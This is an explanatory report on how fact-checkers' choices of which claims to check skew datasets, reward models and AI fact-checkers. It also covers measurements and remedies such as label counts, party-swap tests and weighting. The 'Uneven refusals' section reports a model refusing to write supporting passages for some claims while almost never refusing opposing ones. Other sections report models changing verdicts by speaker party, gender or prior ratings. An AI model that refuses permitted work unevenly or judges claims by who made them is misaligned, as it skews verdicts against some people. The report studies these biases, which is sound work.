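There is also evidence against the pretraining explanation. Ceron and colleagues found that the positions models expressed correlated strongly with those in training data, except for Pythia. Its correlation of 0.66 was not statistically significant, possibly because it often failed to give valid answers. *Only a Little to the Left* reports that raw models are close to neutral, so any inherited lean would have to stay mostly hidden until fine-tuning.

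Another possibility is that the left-leaning statements are more factually accurate, so rewarding truth correctly favours them. The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. One would expect the largest lean on climate change, where the scientific evidence clearly favours one side, but the models trained on truth had a larger lean on labor unions and LGBTQ+ rights. Many of the test statements are also about what a government should do, which facts alone can't prove true or false. Researchers could test this explanation by scoring those statements separately from factual ones.

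*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues more broadly that the usual goals of alignment rest on assumptions that correlate with left-leaning principles. Fulay and colleagues' result is relevant because they left out helpfulness and harmlessness, but their data can't show whether the lean comes from a link between truth and the left or from a flaw in how datasets represent truth.

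The test pairs may also be flawed. GPT-3.5 may have written better arguments for the left than for the right, even though it was told to match their style and length. When the researchers had a small Gemma model classify the statements, its classifications were more confident for the left-leaning ones than for the right-leaning ones, some of which expressed conservative ideas in liberal-sounding language. This mismatch could narrow the measured gap rather than widen it.

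Elle compared seven open reward models with Americans' answers to 493 survey questions. The models apparently included two of the three preference-trained ones in which Fulay and colleagues had found a left lean. The seven models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education, groups one would not expect a simple left lean to favour. The measured lean may therefore depend a good deal on the questions.

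Associations from pretraining are the best-supported of these explanations, but style is a strong alternative. Neither Fulay and colleagues nor any later experiment has established the cause.

### The missing experiment on fact-checked claims

Fulay and colleagues' results on Wikipedia facts and science questions can't be used to predict what a reward model would learn from PolitiFact, so they neither show nor rule out an effect of fact-checkers' selection. They do show that a left lean in a reward model trained on PolitiFact's ratings wouldn't be enough to establish such an effect, because the model might lean left for the same unknown reason as one trained on facts about films.

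A better experiment would train the same models on several versions of a fact-checked corpus that differ only in party balance. The PolitiFact claims from Obama's first term would be enough for a small trial. Researchers could drop claims at random to make three training sets of 2,166 claims, each with 1,340 false ones.

| Training set | Republican claims (false / true) | Democratic claims (false / true) | Chance that a Democrat's claim beats a Republican's, from party alone |
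|---|---|---|---|
| PolitiFact's balance | 670 / 300 | 670 / 526 | 64% |
| Equal false shares | 670 / 413 | 670 / 413 | 50% |
| Balance reversed | 670 / 526 | 670 / 300 | 36% |

The researchers would then score the same political test pairs with each of the three reward models. Any lean from pretraining or from the test pairs should appear in all three models, so a difference between the models would suggest that the party balance caused it. Repeating the training with names and parties hidden would show how much of the effect depends on those cues.

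The researchers would drop claims at random from a set that editors had already chosen, so this design wouldn't reproduce the way editors pick claims. To simulate those choices, they would need a pool in which someone had checked every claim, such as the debates covered by Demagog.cz. They could simulate an editor who is four times as likely to pick a false claim as a true one from one party and nine times as likely from another, then swap the parties and train again. With Czech debates, they would also need a model that handles Czech and a test suited to more than two parties.

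There seems to be no published experiment of either kind.

### From the reward model to the language model

Fulay and colleagues measured reward models' scores but did not use the reward models to train a language model. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) tested that step with a different bias in *From Constitutions to Control*. They flipped some preference labels for job recommendations towards gender stereotypes and trained reward models on the labels. They then used each reward model to select the best answer to every prompt, and fine-tuned language models on the selected answers.

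With standard reward models, more bias in the labels led to more stereotyped job recommendations from the language models. The bias also spread to movie recommendations, which weren't part of the training. Biased labels had much less effect with a reward model that adds up scores on separate written criteria, since none of the criteria could directly favour one gender.

The same researchers also deliberately changed political rewards, raising the reward for conservative arguments and lowering it for liberal ones by the same amount. The resulting language models moved to the right, including on topics left out of training.

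The small gaps in Fulay and colleagues' reward models are less certain to have a noticeable effect. Gaebler and colleagues introduced their biases deliberately and fine-tuned on the best answers from a fixed set. They did not use reinforcement learning, in which a model keeps producing new answers and adjusting to their scores. Reinforcement learning could amplify a small gap, as the formula with β suggests.

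### What developers disclose

To find out whether fact-checkers' verdicts shape an existing language model, outsiders need to know what its developer trained it on, and some developers publish this. Ceron and colleagues could examine pretraining data for all three model families they studied, but they could examine data from later training stages only for OLMo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. About 2.5 percent of documents in those later datasets were political, compared with 5.4 percent in the pretraining data, but the political documents leaned further left. Anyone could search the later datasets for PolitiFact's ratings.

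Finding a dataset in the training mix does not prove that it caused a lean. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) traced a slight bias against people in lower-status jobs to one stage of an open training recipe. They searched all 866,138 conversations used at that stage and found no single source for the bias. They describe retraining with and without the suspect data as the decisive test. In a secondary analysis, the effect of fine-tuning on how models treat party labels varied with the underlying model.

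Outsiders can't run that test on commercial models whose developers release neither the training data nor the raw model. None of these studies shows whether a commercial developer has used fact-checkers' verdicts as reward labels, and outsiders can't infer it from a model's political lean, because reward models can lean left without being trained on those verdicts.

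## Do language models used as fact-checkers repeat the pattern?

Many people ask a chatbot whether a claim is true instead of using a specially trained classifier. According to the news site Indicator, "@grok is this true?" was the most common message users sent to Grok in the six months after X added it to the platform.

A language model used as a fact-checker could reproduce the selection effects in fact-checkers' work by repeating their published verdicts or by trusting a new claim less because of who made it. Its rate of agreement with fact-checkers is not enough to show whether it does either, since a model may match a PolitiFact rating because it has relevant knowledge, because the rating was in its training data, or because it found the article online.

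### Matching PolitiFact's six ratings

*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek on 6,137 claims that PolitiFact checked between 2007 and October 2024. Each model received the claim and its source, and had to choose one of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not enough information".

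The researchers scored the models by macro F1. For a single rating, such as Half True, F1 combines precision and recall. Precision is the fraction of the model's Half True answers that PolitiFact also rated Half True, and recall is the fraction of PolitiFact's Half True claims that the model labeled Half True.

*F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)*

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six ratings. PolitiFact rated 31 percent of these claims False. A model that always answered "False" would have a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 1 for that rating, which gives an F1 of 0.48. Its F1 for the other five would be 0, so its macro F1 would be 0.08.

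The table shows macro F1 for six of the models, first with the claim alone and then with different kinds of help. The summaries are of PolitiFact's own articles.

| Model | Claim alone | With web search | With six summaries | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| o1 | 0.38 | not tested | 0.91 | not tested |
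| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.31 | not tested | 0.89 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.14 | not tested | 0.38 | not tested |

Given only the claim, even the best model, o1, did poorly. GPT-4o matched PolitiFact's exact rating for 27 percent of the claims, fewer than if it had always answered "False".

These scores don't show that the models got most of the facts wrong, because a model that called a Pants on Fire claim False would lose as much as one that called it True. Human fact-checkers also often disagree about such distinctions, as Lim found for PolitiFact and the Washington Post.

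The low scores suggest that the models had not memorised most of PolitiFact's ratings. A model that had memorised them would have matched far more, including the arbitrary ones. A model could still have learned that a rumour was debunked without learning which of the lower ratings PolitiFact gave it.

### High scores from copied verdicts

The large improvement came from a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact's articles. For each claim, a search program retrieved the most similar summaries and added them to the model's prompt. For 98 percent of claims, the top six results included the summary of PolitiFact's article about that claim. Every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets.

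To score well, a model therefore only had to recognise the matching summary and repeat its last few words. DeVerna and colleagues concluded that leading models can infer the correct label from evidence when they have good information. But that information included the label, so the experiment can't show whether the models weighed the evidence or copied the answer. Deleting the verdicts wouldn't fully fix this, because GPT-3.5, which wrote the summaries, was given each verdict and instructed to focus on the article's main conclusion.

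Web search gave some models a similar shortcut. GPT-4o with search linked to PolitiFact's article on the same claim in 46 percent of its answers. It gave no link in another 36 percent, so it may have found the article in more than 46 percent of cases. Gemini 2.0 Flash with search almost never gave links, and search didn't improve its score.

A model can match every PolitiFact verdict and still reproduce any skew in which claims PolitiFact chose to check. In the earlier example of two equally truthful parties, such a model would have a macro F1 of 1 while labelling 50 percent of one party's checked claims false and 69 percent of the other's. The skew can't lower the score because the test contains only claims that PolitiFact chose.

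The models were prompted to answer "Not enough information" when the summaries weren't relevant, but they often gave a rating when the matching summary was missing and sometimes declined to give one when it was there. Only about 3 percent of cases lacked the matching summary, so the test provides little evidence about how the models would perform in ordinary use, where most statements have no matching article.

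The search program could also lead a model to judge new claims by the speaker's record. Its queries included the speaker's name, so for a statement that PolitiFact had never checked, the most similar summaries would probably include other fact-checks of the same person. If the program retrieved six earlier checks for each of two politicians, one from each party, about three of the verdicts would be false for one politician and about four for the other. A model might then be more doubtful of the second politician's new statement. DeVerna and colleagues broke their results down by rating and by year but not by party, so they provide no evidence on the size of this effect.

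### The politics of the cited sources

DeVerna and colleagues also examined which websites the two GPT models with search cited. The models cited PolitiFact most often, and FactCheck.org, Snopes, Wikipedia, the Associated Press and CNN were also in the top ten. The cited sites generally had high reliability scores and leaned left, even with PolitiFact excluded.

Political lean was measured by who had shared each site on Twitter, from −1 for a site shared only by Democrats to +1 for one shared only by Republicans. PolitiFact scored about −0.3. The score describes a site's audience, not the slant of its articles, and a site with a left-leaning audience can still report an unemployment figure correctly.

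The researchers suggest that the lean could come from the models, their search tools, or a correlation between accuracy and political lean among the available sources, for which they cite Fulay and colleagues' work on truth and political bias. The choice of claims may also contribute. If PolitiFact checks more false claims by Republicans, a model searching for rebuttals may more often end up on sites that Democrats tend to share. Running the same models on a balanced set of claims would show how much of the lean remains.

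### Newer models

The newest models in that study date from March 2025. No one seems to have published a repeat of the six-rating test with models from late 2026, but AlDahoul and Zaki tested seven commercial models on an easier version in October 2026. They used 800 PolitiFact claims, left out those rated Half True or Mostly False, and asked only whether each claim was true or false.

The researchers reported balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on true claims and its accuracy on false ones. Guessing would score 0.5. The seven models ranged from 0.62 for GPT-5.4 mini to 0.79 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. They turned reasoning off or kept it low, so the scores probably understate what these models can do.

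The two weakest models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, labeled 68 to 70 percent of the true claims false. Their balanced accuracy implies that they also labeled more than 90 percent of the false claims false, so their main error was labeling too many claims false. The prompt may have contributed to this by telling the models that they were helping a fact-checking team. If the models had learned in training that claims sent to fact-checkers are usually false, they could have applied that pattern here.

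Because of PolitiFact's selection, a model that wrongly rejects 70 percent of these true claims may do much better on ordinary true statements.

Tests that contain only false claims can't detect whether a model wrongly labels true claims as false. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots, including ChatGPT-5.2 and Claude, on ten false claims that were spreading online in January 2026, so a chatbot that called every claim false would have passed. The chatbots repeated the false claims more than 28 percent of the time.

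### The same claim from a different person

AlDahoul and Zaki mainly tested whether a model's verdict changes when only the person posting the claim changes. They presented PolitiFact claims as social media posts from invented accounts. In one example, a claim about how much Connecticut makes from slot machines came from a line cook in one version and an accountant in another. The accounts also had randomly chosen details such as age, origin, star sign and favourite colour.

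One study compared six families of open models before and after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning increased doubt about people in lower-status jobs in only two models, OLMo-2 32B and Tülu-3 70B, both of which were trained with the Tülu-3 recipe. Meta's own fine-tuning of the Llama model underlying Tülu-3 70B did not produce the effect, which suggests that the recipe caused it.

The job effect was less than one percentage point. Fine-tuning had changed reactions to a poster's favourite colour by about as much, so the researchers used a statistical test that allowed for such meaningless shifts. The job effect still passed this test, though only narrowly for OLMo-2, where it had also appeared in two earlier runs. When OLMo-2 had to choose between "true" and "false", changing the job changed about 2 percent of the verdicts, and after fine-tuning these changes favoured neither group overall.

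None of the seven commercial models doubted people in lower-status jobs more. Claude Haiku 4.5 was 0.6 points more lenient towards them on a scale from 0 to 100.

### A poster's earlier ratings

A poster's record affected the commercial models much more. **All seven rated a claim more likely to be false when the account posting it had two earlier posts rated false** than when the account had no fact-check history. Six of the models gave scores from 0 to 100, and their average increases ranged from 1.3 to 7 points. For GPT-4o, the researchers read the probability of "false" directly, and the increase was equivalent to a rise from 50 to about 75 percent.

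AlDahoul and Zaki included the record only to check that the models were using the account information, but it allows fact-checkers' past choices about what to check to affect new verdicts. Suppose two accounts have each posted 20 false claims, and fact-checkers have rated two of the first account's false posts and none of the second's. If both accounts then post the same new claim, all seven models would probably score the first account's post as more likely to be false, although the two accounts have been equally unreliable.

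If a platform then sent the highest-scoring posts to fact-checkers, the first account would get more checks and probably more false ratings, which would raise its future scores further. LIAR's credit histories give a classifier similar information about a speaker's past ratings.

Using an account's record can be reasonable, since people who have posted falsehoods before may well do so again. But two false ratings out of two checked posts are different evidence from two out of 50, and the note in the experiment didn't include the number of checks. The commercial test also had no version with two earlier posts rated true, so it can't show whether a good record would have helped the poster as much as a bad one hurt.

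The poster's record shifted the scores that Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave, but it barely changed their one-word verdicts. The problem would therefore affect a platform that ranks posts by score more than a person who asks one of these models for a true-or-false answer.

### Speaker gender on LIAR's claims

Chalehchaleh, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2026) varied the speaker's gender in *Unequal Verdicts*. They took 8,243 statements from LIAR, gave each one three versions of the speaker's job title, such as "Assembly Member", "Assemblyman" and "Assemblywoman", and asked six models whether each statement was true or false.

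Swapping the male and female titles changed 6.5 to 23.6 percent of the verdicts, depending on the model. For example, GPT-4.1 mini labeled as true a claim that Abraham Lincoln tried to arm the slaves when it came from a "Male Judge", but labeled it false when it came from a "Female Judge".

But models can also give different answers to an identical prompt. The researchers used each model's default settings, which usually include some randomness, and ran every prompt five times. They didn't report how often repeating a prompt changed the verdict, so it's unclear how many of the changes came from gender. AlDahoul and Zaki happened to submit their Claude prompts twice, and 3 to 4 percent of the verdicts differed.

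The net direction of the changes is better evidence of a gender effect, since random changes should roughly cancel out. Gemma-3 12B and Llama-3.1 8B each labeled about 2.3 percentage points more statements false when the speaker was male. Phi-4 and Qwen-3 labeled more statements false when the speaker was female, but by less than one point, and GPT-4.1 mini showed no significant difference. Chalehchaleh and colleagues therefore have good evidence of small gender effects that differ between models, but weaker evidence for their conclusion that gender alone causes substantial instability.

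### Changing the party label

A similar experiment with party labels would test directly whether models repeat a partisan pattern, but in the best-documented one, the models did not judge whether statements were true. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2025, *LLMs as annotators*) took 200 statements about immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They attributed each statement to the Greens, the Social Democrats, the conservative People's Party, the far-right Freedom Party or no party, and asked four OpenAI and Meta models whether it was positive, neutral or negative about immigration.

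A Green label made the models 13.9 percentage points more likely to call a statement positive, and a Freedom Party label made them 17.2 points more likely to call it negative. In an earlier experiment with the same statements, human coders reacted only to those two labels, but the models also reacted to those of the two centrist parties. Telling the models to ignore the party didn't remove the effect. A second set of statements, mostly about less divisive topics, showed no systematic differences between parties.

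A speaker's party can be a reasonable clue to what a vague statement means. A promise to "take care of" the immigration situation suggests one policy from the Greens and another from the Freedom Party. Party is a much poorer clue to whether a specific figure is correct, so these results can't be used to predict how much a party label would change a true-or-false verdict. They do show that telling a model to ignore party isn't a reliable safeguard.

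AlDahoul and Zaki tested whether party labels affect models' truth judgments, using 552 politically neutral PolitiFact claims and accounts that said "Proud Democrat", "Proud Republican" or neither. Fine-tuning shifted Tülu-3 70B towards doubting Republicans more than Democrats, by roughly 2.5 percentage points for a claim otherwise judged equally likely to be true or false. Meta's Llama shifted in the same direction by less than a point, and OLMo-2 shifted about a point the other way. The researchers left out political claims so that a label wouldn't clash with the content, but a party effect seems most likely on those claims. Their test of commercial models didn't include party labels.

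They also cite a code repository that Zhanar Lamasheva created in October 2026, which changes party labels on LIAR's own claims. This is closer to the experiment needed here, but its results don't seem to have been published in a paper. Any such experiment has to deal with statements whose speaker is recognisable. If a model recognises a well-known remark by Trump, attributing it to a Democrat may have little effect.

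### Verdicts on real posts

AI assistants already rate posts by real Republicans and Democrats on X. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) uses about 1.67 million English-language fact-check requests that users made to Grok and Perplexity between February and September 2025. Both assistants were more likely to rate posts from Republican-leaning accounts as inaccurate than posts from Democratic-leaning ones. Community Notes shows a gap in the same direction.

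Users chose which posts to ask about, so these ratings also have a selection problem. Both Democrats and Republicans asked more often about Republicans' posts. If they also favored doubtful posts more strongly when choosing among Republicans' posts than among Democrats', the gap in ratings would be larger than the gap across all posts. It could instead be smaller, if they favored doubtful posts more strongly among Democrats' posts.

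The partisanship of the people asking doesn't seem to explain the gap. Users who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans, while those who asked Perplexity were more likely to be Democrats, yet both assistants' ratings leaned the same way. The ratings may reflect the posts' content, their authors, or fact-checks the assistants found online. The data can't separate these explanations, because nobody showed the assistants the same post under a different author's name.

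*@Grok Is This True?* also reports that Grok and Perplexity often disagreed. They agreed on 52.6 percent of the posts that both rated, and on 13.6 percent one rated the post true and the other rated it false. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5 percent of the time and Perplexity 57.7 percent, while the fact-checkers agreed with one another 64 percent of the time. Versions of Grok that the researchers accessed directly, outside X, agreed with the fact-checkers about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. A result for one version of an assistant may therefore not apply to another version with the same name.

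### Uneven refusals

Some fact-checking systems ask a language model to write about a claim before they search for evidence. In *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, Bakke and Heggelund (2025) studied a system that has a model write imaginary fact-check passages, then searches for real documents that resemble them. For each of 500 claims from AVeriTeC, they told Llama 3.1 8B to write passages supporting the claim, opposing it or giving both sides.

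The model refused at least once to write in support of 94 claims, including the claim that 5G causes COVID-19, but there were only two it refused to write against. The system asked for eight passages per claim, and the model refused 214 of the 4,000 supporting passages, so it still wrote some support for most of the affected claims.

This could tilt the search for evidence against certain claims. Switching from supporting to opposing passages changed about half of the retrieved documents, but it changed the final verdicts much less. Supporting passages raised the share of claims the system labeled "supported" by 4 percentage points over its usual level, and opposing passages didn't change that share.

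Bakke and Heggelund describe the refusals as a built-in negative bias and suggest that the model refuses to defend claims it treats as false. They didn't compare refusal rates for true and false claims, though AVeriTeC's labels would allow it. The refusals would do little harm to accurate statements if nearly all of the 94 claims were false, but if many were true, the system would have a harder time finding evidence for them. Checking whether the refusals affect one side's claims more would also require a breakdown by party.

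## How can a dataset builder measure and reduce the skew?

A dataset builder can measure how well party and speaker predict the labels, and whether a trained model relies on them, but can't see the claims that fact-checkers passed over. These measurements take little work, while most remedies take more work or depend on an assumption about how honest each party is.

### Counting labels

The simplest test is to tabulate labels by party. *Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* (2025) includes such a table for LIAR, covering Republican and Democratic claims labeled simply true or false.

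| | True | False | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican | 808 | 1,299 | 62% |
| Democrat | 807 | 633 | 44% |

The true examples are split almost evenly between the parties, so nearly all the imbalance is in the false ones. Someone who guessed "false" for every Republican claim and "true" for every Democratic one would be right 59 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for always guessing "false".

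The builder should repeat the table for each year and each fact-checking site, because a contested primary or a change of government can reverse a pattern without the reversal showing in the pooled figures. Recording when the labels were copied also helps. Domínguez Hernández and colleagues recall that Western media widely dismissed the idea that COVID-19 came from a Wuhan laboratory for most of 2020, and that fact-checkers changed their position in 2021. A corpus copied before the change would keep the old verdict.

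A table like this shows that a party cue exists, but not where it came from.

### Predicting the label without the claim

The builder can also train a small model on the speaker fields alone. A common score for such a model is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1.

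In *A Cognitively Grounded Bayesian Framework for Misinformation Susceptibility* (2026), a baseline that used speaker-history counts reached an AUC of 1.000 on LIAR. A perfect score is a sign of the leak in LIAR's credit histories, and the paper rightly treats the result as an artefact. Its preferred model used the history only in compressed form but still scored 0.930. That is suspiciously high for LIAR, so some of the leak probably remained.

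If the score is near-perfect, the builder should drop the field or fix the leak. A middling score is harder to act on, because it shows that the speaker's record predicts the label but not that a model with access to the text would use it. A low score shows only that the speaker fields are weak predictors of the label. To find names and topics that predict it, the builder needs to train a word-count model, like the one Zhou and colleagues used, and read its most heavily weighted words.

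### Comparing errors and swapping parties

The builder should compare across parties how often a trained classifier labels true claims false and how often it labels false claims true. The builder needs both rates to tell whether the classifier is biased against one party or just less accurate on its claims.

*Examining Alignment of Large Language Models through Representative Heuristics* made this kind of comparison by prompting language models rather than training them on LIAR's labels. The models judged each statement alone, with the speaker, with the party, and with both. Giving them the party produced a discrepancy in accuracy. This is evidence about associations the models already had, so a classifier trained on LIAR could behave differently.

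Small test sets make the comparison between parties imprecise. If a classifier wrongly rejects about 30 percent of 200 true claims from each party, the margin of error on the difference is about nine percentage points, so a gap of five could easily be chance. Even a large gap doesn't prove that the classifier learned a shortcut. If one party has a higher share of false claims, a classifier will usually reject a larger share of that party's true claims, even when a given score corresponds to the same probability of being false for both parties. Error rates that are equal on checked claims may also differ on unchecked ones.

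A swap test gets closer to the cause because it holds the claim fixed. The builder changes "Republican" to "Democrat" in the speaker field, scores the claim again, and averages the change over many claims. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) describes a similar test for systems that weigh evidence from several sources. It swaps the "high" and "low" reliability labels on the evidence without changing the text or source names. The system may become less confident after the swap, but its verdict should stay the same. A four-billion-parameter model changed its verdict on two sample claims from AVeriTeC in all five training runs, so the failure wasn't an accident of one run, though two samples are too few to show how common it is.

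Names inside a claim are harder to swap. Changing "Republicans" to "Democrats" in "Republicans voted against the bill" may make the claim false, in which case the score should change. The builder therefore has to swap parties in the speaker field, or pick claims whose truth doesn't depend on which party is named. Even if the scores stay the same after the swap, the classifier may still rely on proxies. It could ignore the word "Republican" and still react to mentions of border security.

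### Testing on unfamiliar data

Verhoeven and colleagues held back different kinds of news article from training and measured how much worse their model did on them. They scored the model with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.

| Articles held back from training | Score on familiar kinds | Score on the held-back kind |
|---|---|---|
| About COVID-19 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
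| From other years | 0.46 | 0.33 |
| On the smallest topics | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| From the less prolific publishers | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| From left-leaning publishers | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| From right-leaning publishers | 0.56 | 0.19 |

The model performed well on a new event but badly on a new political side. These labels describe publishers, so the sizes of these differences may not apply to fact-checked claims, but anyone with LIAR could run the same test by training on one party's claims and testing on the other's. Tests on later years should include a year without an election. Chuai and colleagues found that false claims mention politicians most in the months before elections, so a classifier that relies on names may look better then.

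A model trained on one fact-checker's data can do poorly on another's. Pelrine and colleagues trained RoBERTa on LIAR and tested it on the English part of CT-FAN-22, another misinformation dataset. With three possible labels, it was right 50 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for GPT-4. Differences in format and rating scale may explain some of the shortfall. One such test is too few, because results can depend heavily on which sources are chosen. When Zhou and colleagues tested a model on unfamiliar news sites, its accuracy had a standard deviation of 12 points across five random choices of sites.

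If two fact-checkers both prefer to check startling claims, a shortcut based on startling wording will still pass this test. To detect it, the builder needs statements that nobody selected for seeming doubtful.

### Weighting by the chance of being checked

Survey researchers correct for uneven sampling by weighting each response by one divided by its chance of being in the sample. A dataset builder could weight claims the same way, given a record of the unchecked ones. Suppose someone has logged 1,000 statements by one party and sorted them into three kinds.

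| Kind of statement | Made | Checked | Rated false | Weight | Estimated false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on opponents | 200 | 100 | 60 | 2 | 120 |
| Boasts about a record | 300 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Routine statements | 500 | 0 | – | – | unknown |

Among the checked claims, 66 of 130 are false, or 51 percent. Weighting lowers the estimate for attacks and boasts together to 180 of 500, or 36 percent. Weighting can't account for the routine statements, because none of them were checked. Depending on how many of those are false, the party's overall base rate could be anywhere from 18 to 68 percent.

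Weighting also works only if editors chose at random within each kind of statement. If, within each kind, they were twice as likely to check a false statement as a true one, the right estimate would be 24 percent instead of 36. Weighting makes the estimate noisier as well. Each checked boast counts as ten, so one mistaken rating of a boast shifts the count by ten statements. By a standard formula, the 130 claims give an estimate about as precise as 74 equally weighted ones would.

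The main obstacle is that no widely used corpus comes with a list of the claims that editors turned down, although Newtral's shared platform and Agence France-Presse's meeting records contain such claims.

### Balancing, deleting and filtering

A builder without a log can still rebalance the corpus. Dropping 665 of the 1,299 false Republican claims in the LIAR table would give both parties a false share of 44 percent, but it would remove almost a fifth of the whole set. Giving the false Republican claims less weight instead would keep every example. With either method, party alone would no longer predict the label.

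Balancing treats the parties as equally honest. If Republicans make more false statements, a classifier trained on the balanced data will underestimate the chance that a Republican's claim is false. Some builders may accept this because they want claims judged without regard to who made them. That is defensible, but they should document it as a choice, not as the correction of an error. Balancing the totals also leaves imbalances within topics, but a builder who balances every topic in every year will soon run out of claims.

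Deleting names and party labels avoids any assumption about honesty, but it leaves other cues in the text, such as angry wording and political slant. In the claims that Chuai and colleagues studied, false statements about politicians expressed stronger condemnation of others than true ones did and were more likely to favour Republicans.

To test their masking, Verhoeven and colleagues hid publishers' references to themselves, then trained a model to name the publisher of each article. It scored 0.18 on the Matthews correlation coefficient, better than chance but much worse than the same kind of model did at judging reliability. A dataset builder could similarly train a model to guess the speaker's party from the masked claims, and keep masking until it fails. But many claims would then stop making sense. For example, Pelrine and colleagues' annotators would have called the claim that "the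 senator" voted for a tax increase impossible to judge.

Another option is to keep only claims on which several fact-checkers agree. This removes many doubtful labels from the middle of the scale, but it also removes almost all the other claims. *FACTors* contains 118,112 fact-checked claims, but only 2,977 distinct claims that more than one organisation had checked, and discarding disagreements would shrink that number further. The same paper summarises Lelo's Brazilian data, in which 142 of 600 fact-checks overlapped and 97 of those had matching verdicts, so the filter would keep 16 percent. The remaining claims are mostly popular ones with clear answers. A classifier will score well on them, but the filter may strengthen selection effects because two organisations can choose similar kinds of claims.

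### Collecting claims differently

Greene and colleagues, in *fact checks focus on famous politicians not partisans*, suggest that fact-checkers add checks of a random sample of members of Congress, stratified by state and seniority. This would add politicians PolitiFact has never checked. But if editors still choose which of those members' statements to check, the selection ratio could stay the same, so fact-checkers need to sample the statements randomly too.

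If 20 percent of statements are false, a builder who wants 1,000 false examples from a random sample must pay for about 5,000 checks. Comparing the parties' base rates of falsehood takes far fewer checks. With 400 random statements from each party, about a fifth of them false, the margin of error on the difference is roughly six percentage points, or somewhat more if many statements come from the same people. Those 800 checks are about as many as PolitiFact made of members of Congress from 2018 to 2021. For each party, the builder could then divide the odds of falsehood in the existing corpus by the odds in the sample to get a selection ratio, and use the ratios to correct the larger dataset.

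Demagog.cz's fact-checking of debates is the closest thing to a practical test of exhaustive checking. In its application to the International Fact-Checking Network (2019), the group said that it checks all factual statements regardless of a politician's position or ideology. Přibáň, Hercig and Steinberger (2019), in *Machine Learning Approach to Fact-Checking in West Slavic Languages*, collected 9,082 claims from the site, of which 62 percent were true, 13 percent false, 9 percent misleading and 15 percent unverifiable. In LIAR-New, by contrast, 85 percent of the claims taken from PolitiFact were rated on the false side.

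Přibáň and colleagues trained a simple word-based classifier on equal numbers of true and false Czech claims, and it was right 57 percent of the time. Simple models beat guessing by about the same margin on LIAR, so there is no sign here that exhaustive checking makes wording less informative. On the unbalanced data, the classifier was right 81 percent of the time, slightly less often than if it had always answered "true". Some parties' claims were true more often than others', and a classifier could still learn that difference, but the difference would come from what politicians said in those debates rather than from which statements an editor picked.

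The method takes a lot of work. According to Radio Prague International, Demagog.cz had one full-time fact-checker, and student volunteers did the rest. Greene and colleagues also propose that fact-checkers document the statements they considered and the criteria they used to decide whether each was checkable, which would take far less work. Such a log would supply the weights described above, but only for claims that an editor noticed.

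### Better labels for the same claims

Some remedies improve the labels without changing which claims are selected. In *AVERITEC*, Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) had one annotator read the fact-checking article, write questions about the claim and answer them from web pages, mostly published before the claim. A second annotator, who hadn't seen the article, gave a verdict from those answers alone. If this verdict differed from the first annotator's, new annotators repeated both steps, and the researchers discarded the claim if the verdicts still differed. About a quarter of the claims went through the second round.

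When other annotators redid 100 claims, agreement was 0.62 on one version of kappa and 0.50 on another, which is respectable given that they weren't journalists and had to find the evidence again. A model trained on this data can learn to connect verdicts to evidence, which should make it rely less on who the speaker is. But the second annotator saw only evidence chosen by someone who knew the fact-checker's conclusion, so the check is not fully blind.

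The procedure also did not change the mix of claims. Schlichtkrull and colleagues included every claim labeled "supported" that they could find in their source for the period, but 57 percent of the training claims and 62 percent of the test claims were still labeled "refuted." They attribute this to journalists' preference for checking false or misleading claims.

Using politically balanced crowds addresses the suspicion that fact-checkers' own politics affect the ratings, and in Allen and colleagues' study the crowds' ratings matched fact-checkers' well. In a series of larger experiments, *In Crowd Veritas* (Soprano, 2023) also found that non-experts' judgments often match experts' and improve with experience. Crowds are cheap enough that a dataset builder could have them rate randomly chosen statements, which would address selection as well. So far, though, researchers have mostly given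 them claims that fact-checkers or platforms had already picked, so it isn't clear how well they would do on obscure statements with no coverage to look up.

A separate label for claims that can't be judged keeps a model from learning to guess. Pelrine and colleagues let GPT-4 answer that it was uncertain, and it did so for 906 of LIAR-New's 1,957 claims, including 306 of the 449 that annotators had labeled impossible to judge. Its accuracy on the rest was 92 percent, up from 81 percent when it had to answer every time. But it also declined 248 claims that the annotators considered possible to judge, and on LIAR it declined about three quarters of the claims. The builder would also need to check whether a model declines one party's claims more often, because uneven refusals could create a new skew.

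A label also has to mean the same thing on every site. The Polish Demagog site labeled 4 percent of its claims unverifiable, compared with about 15 percent on the Czech one. Přibáň and colleagues suspect that the Polish site applies the label more strictly.

### Reporting a range

When the builder cannot determine the selection ratio from any of this, they can report results for several assumed values. Aronow and Lee's general method for such cases lets each unit's chance of selection vary between two limits and calculates the lowest and highest averages the population could have. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) builds on their work. *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias* (Tudball, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) narrows such ranges with known facts about the population, such as survey response rates. For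 political claims, a useful fact might be the mix of topics in each party's speeches.

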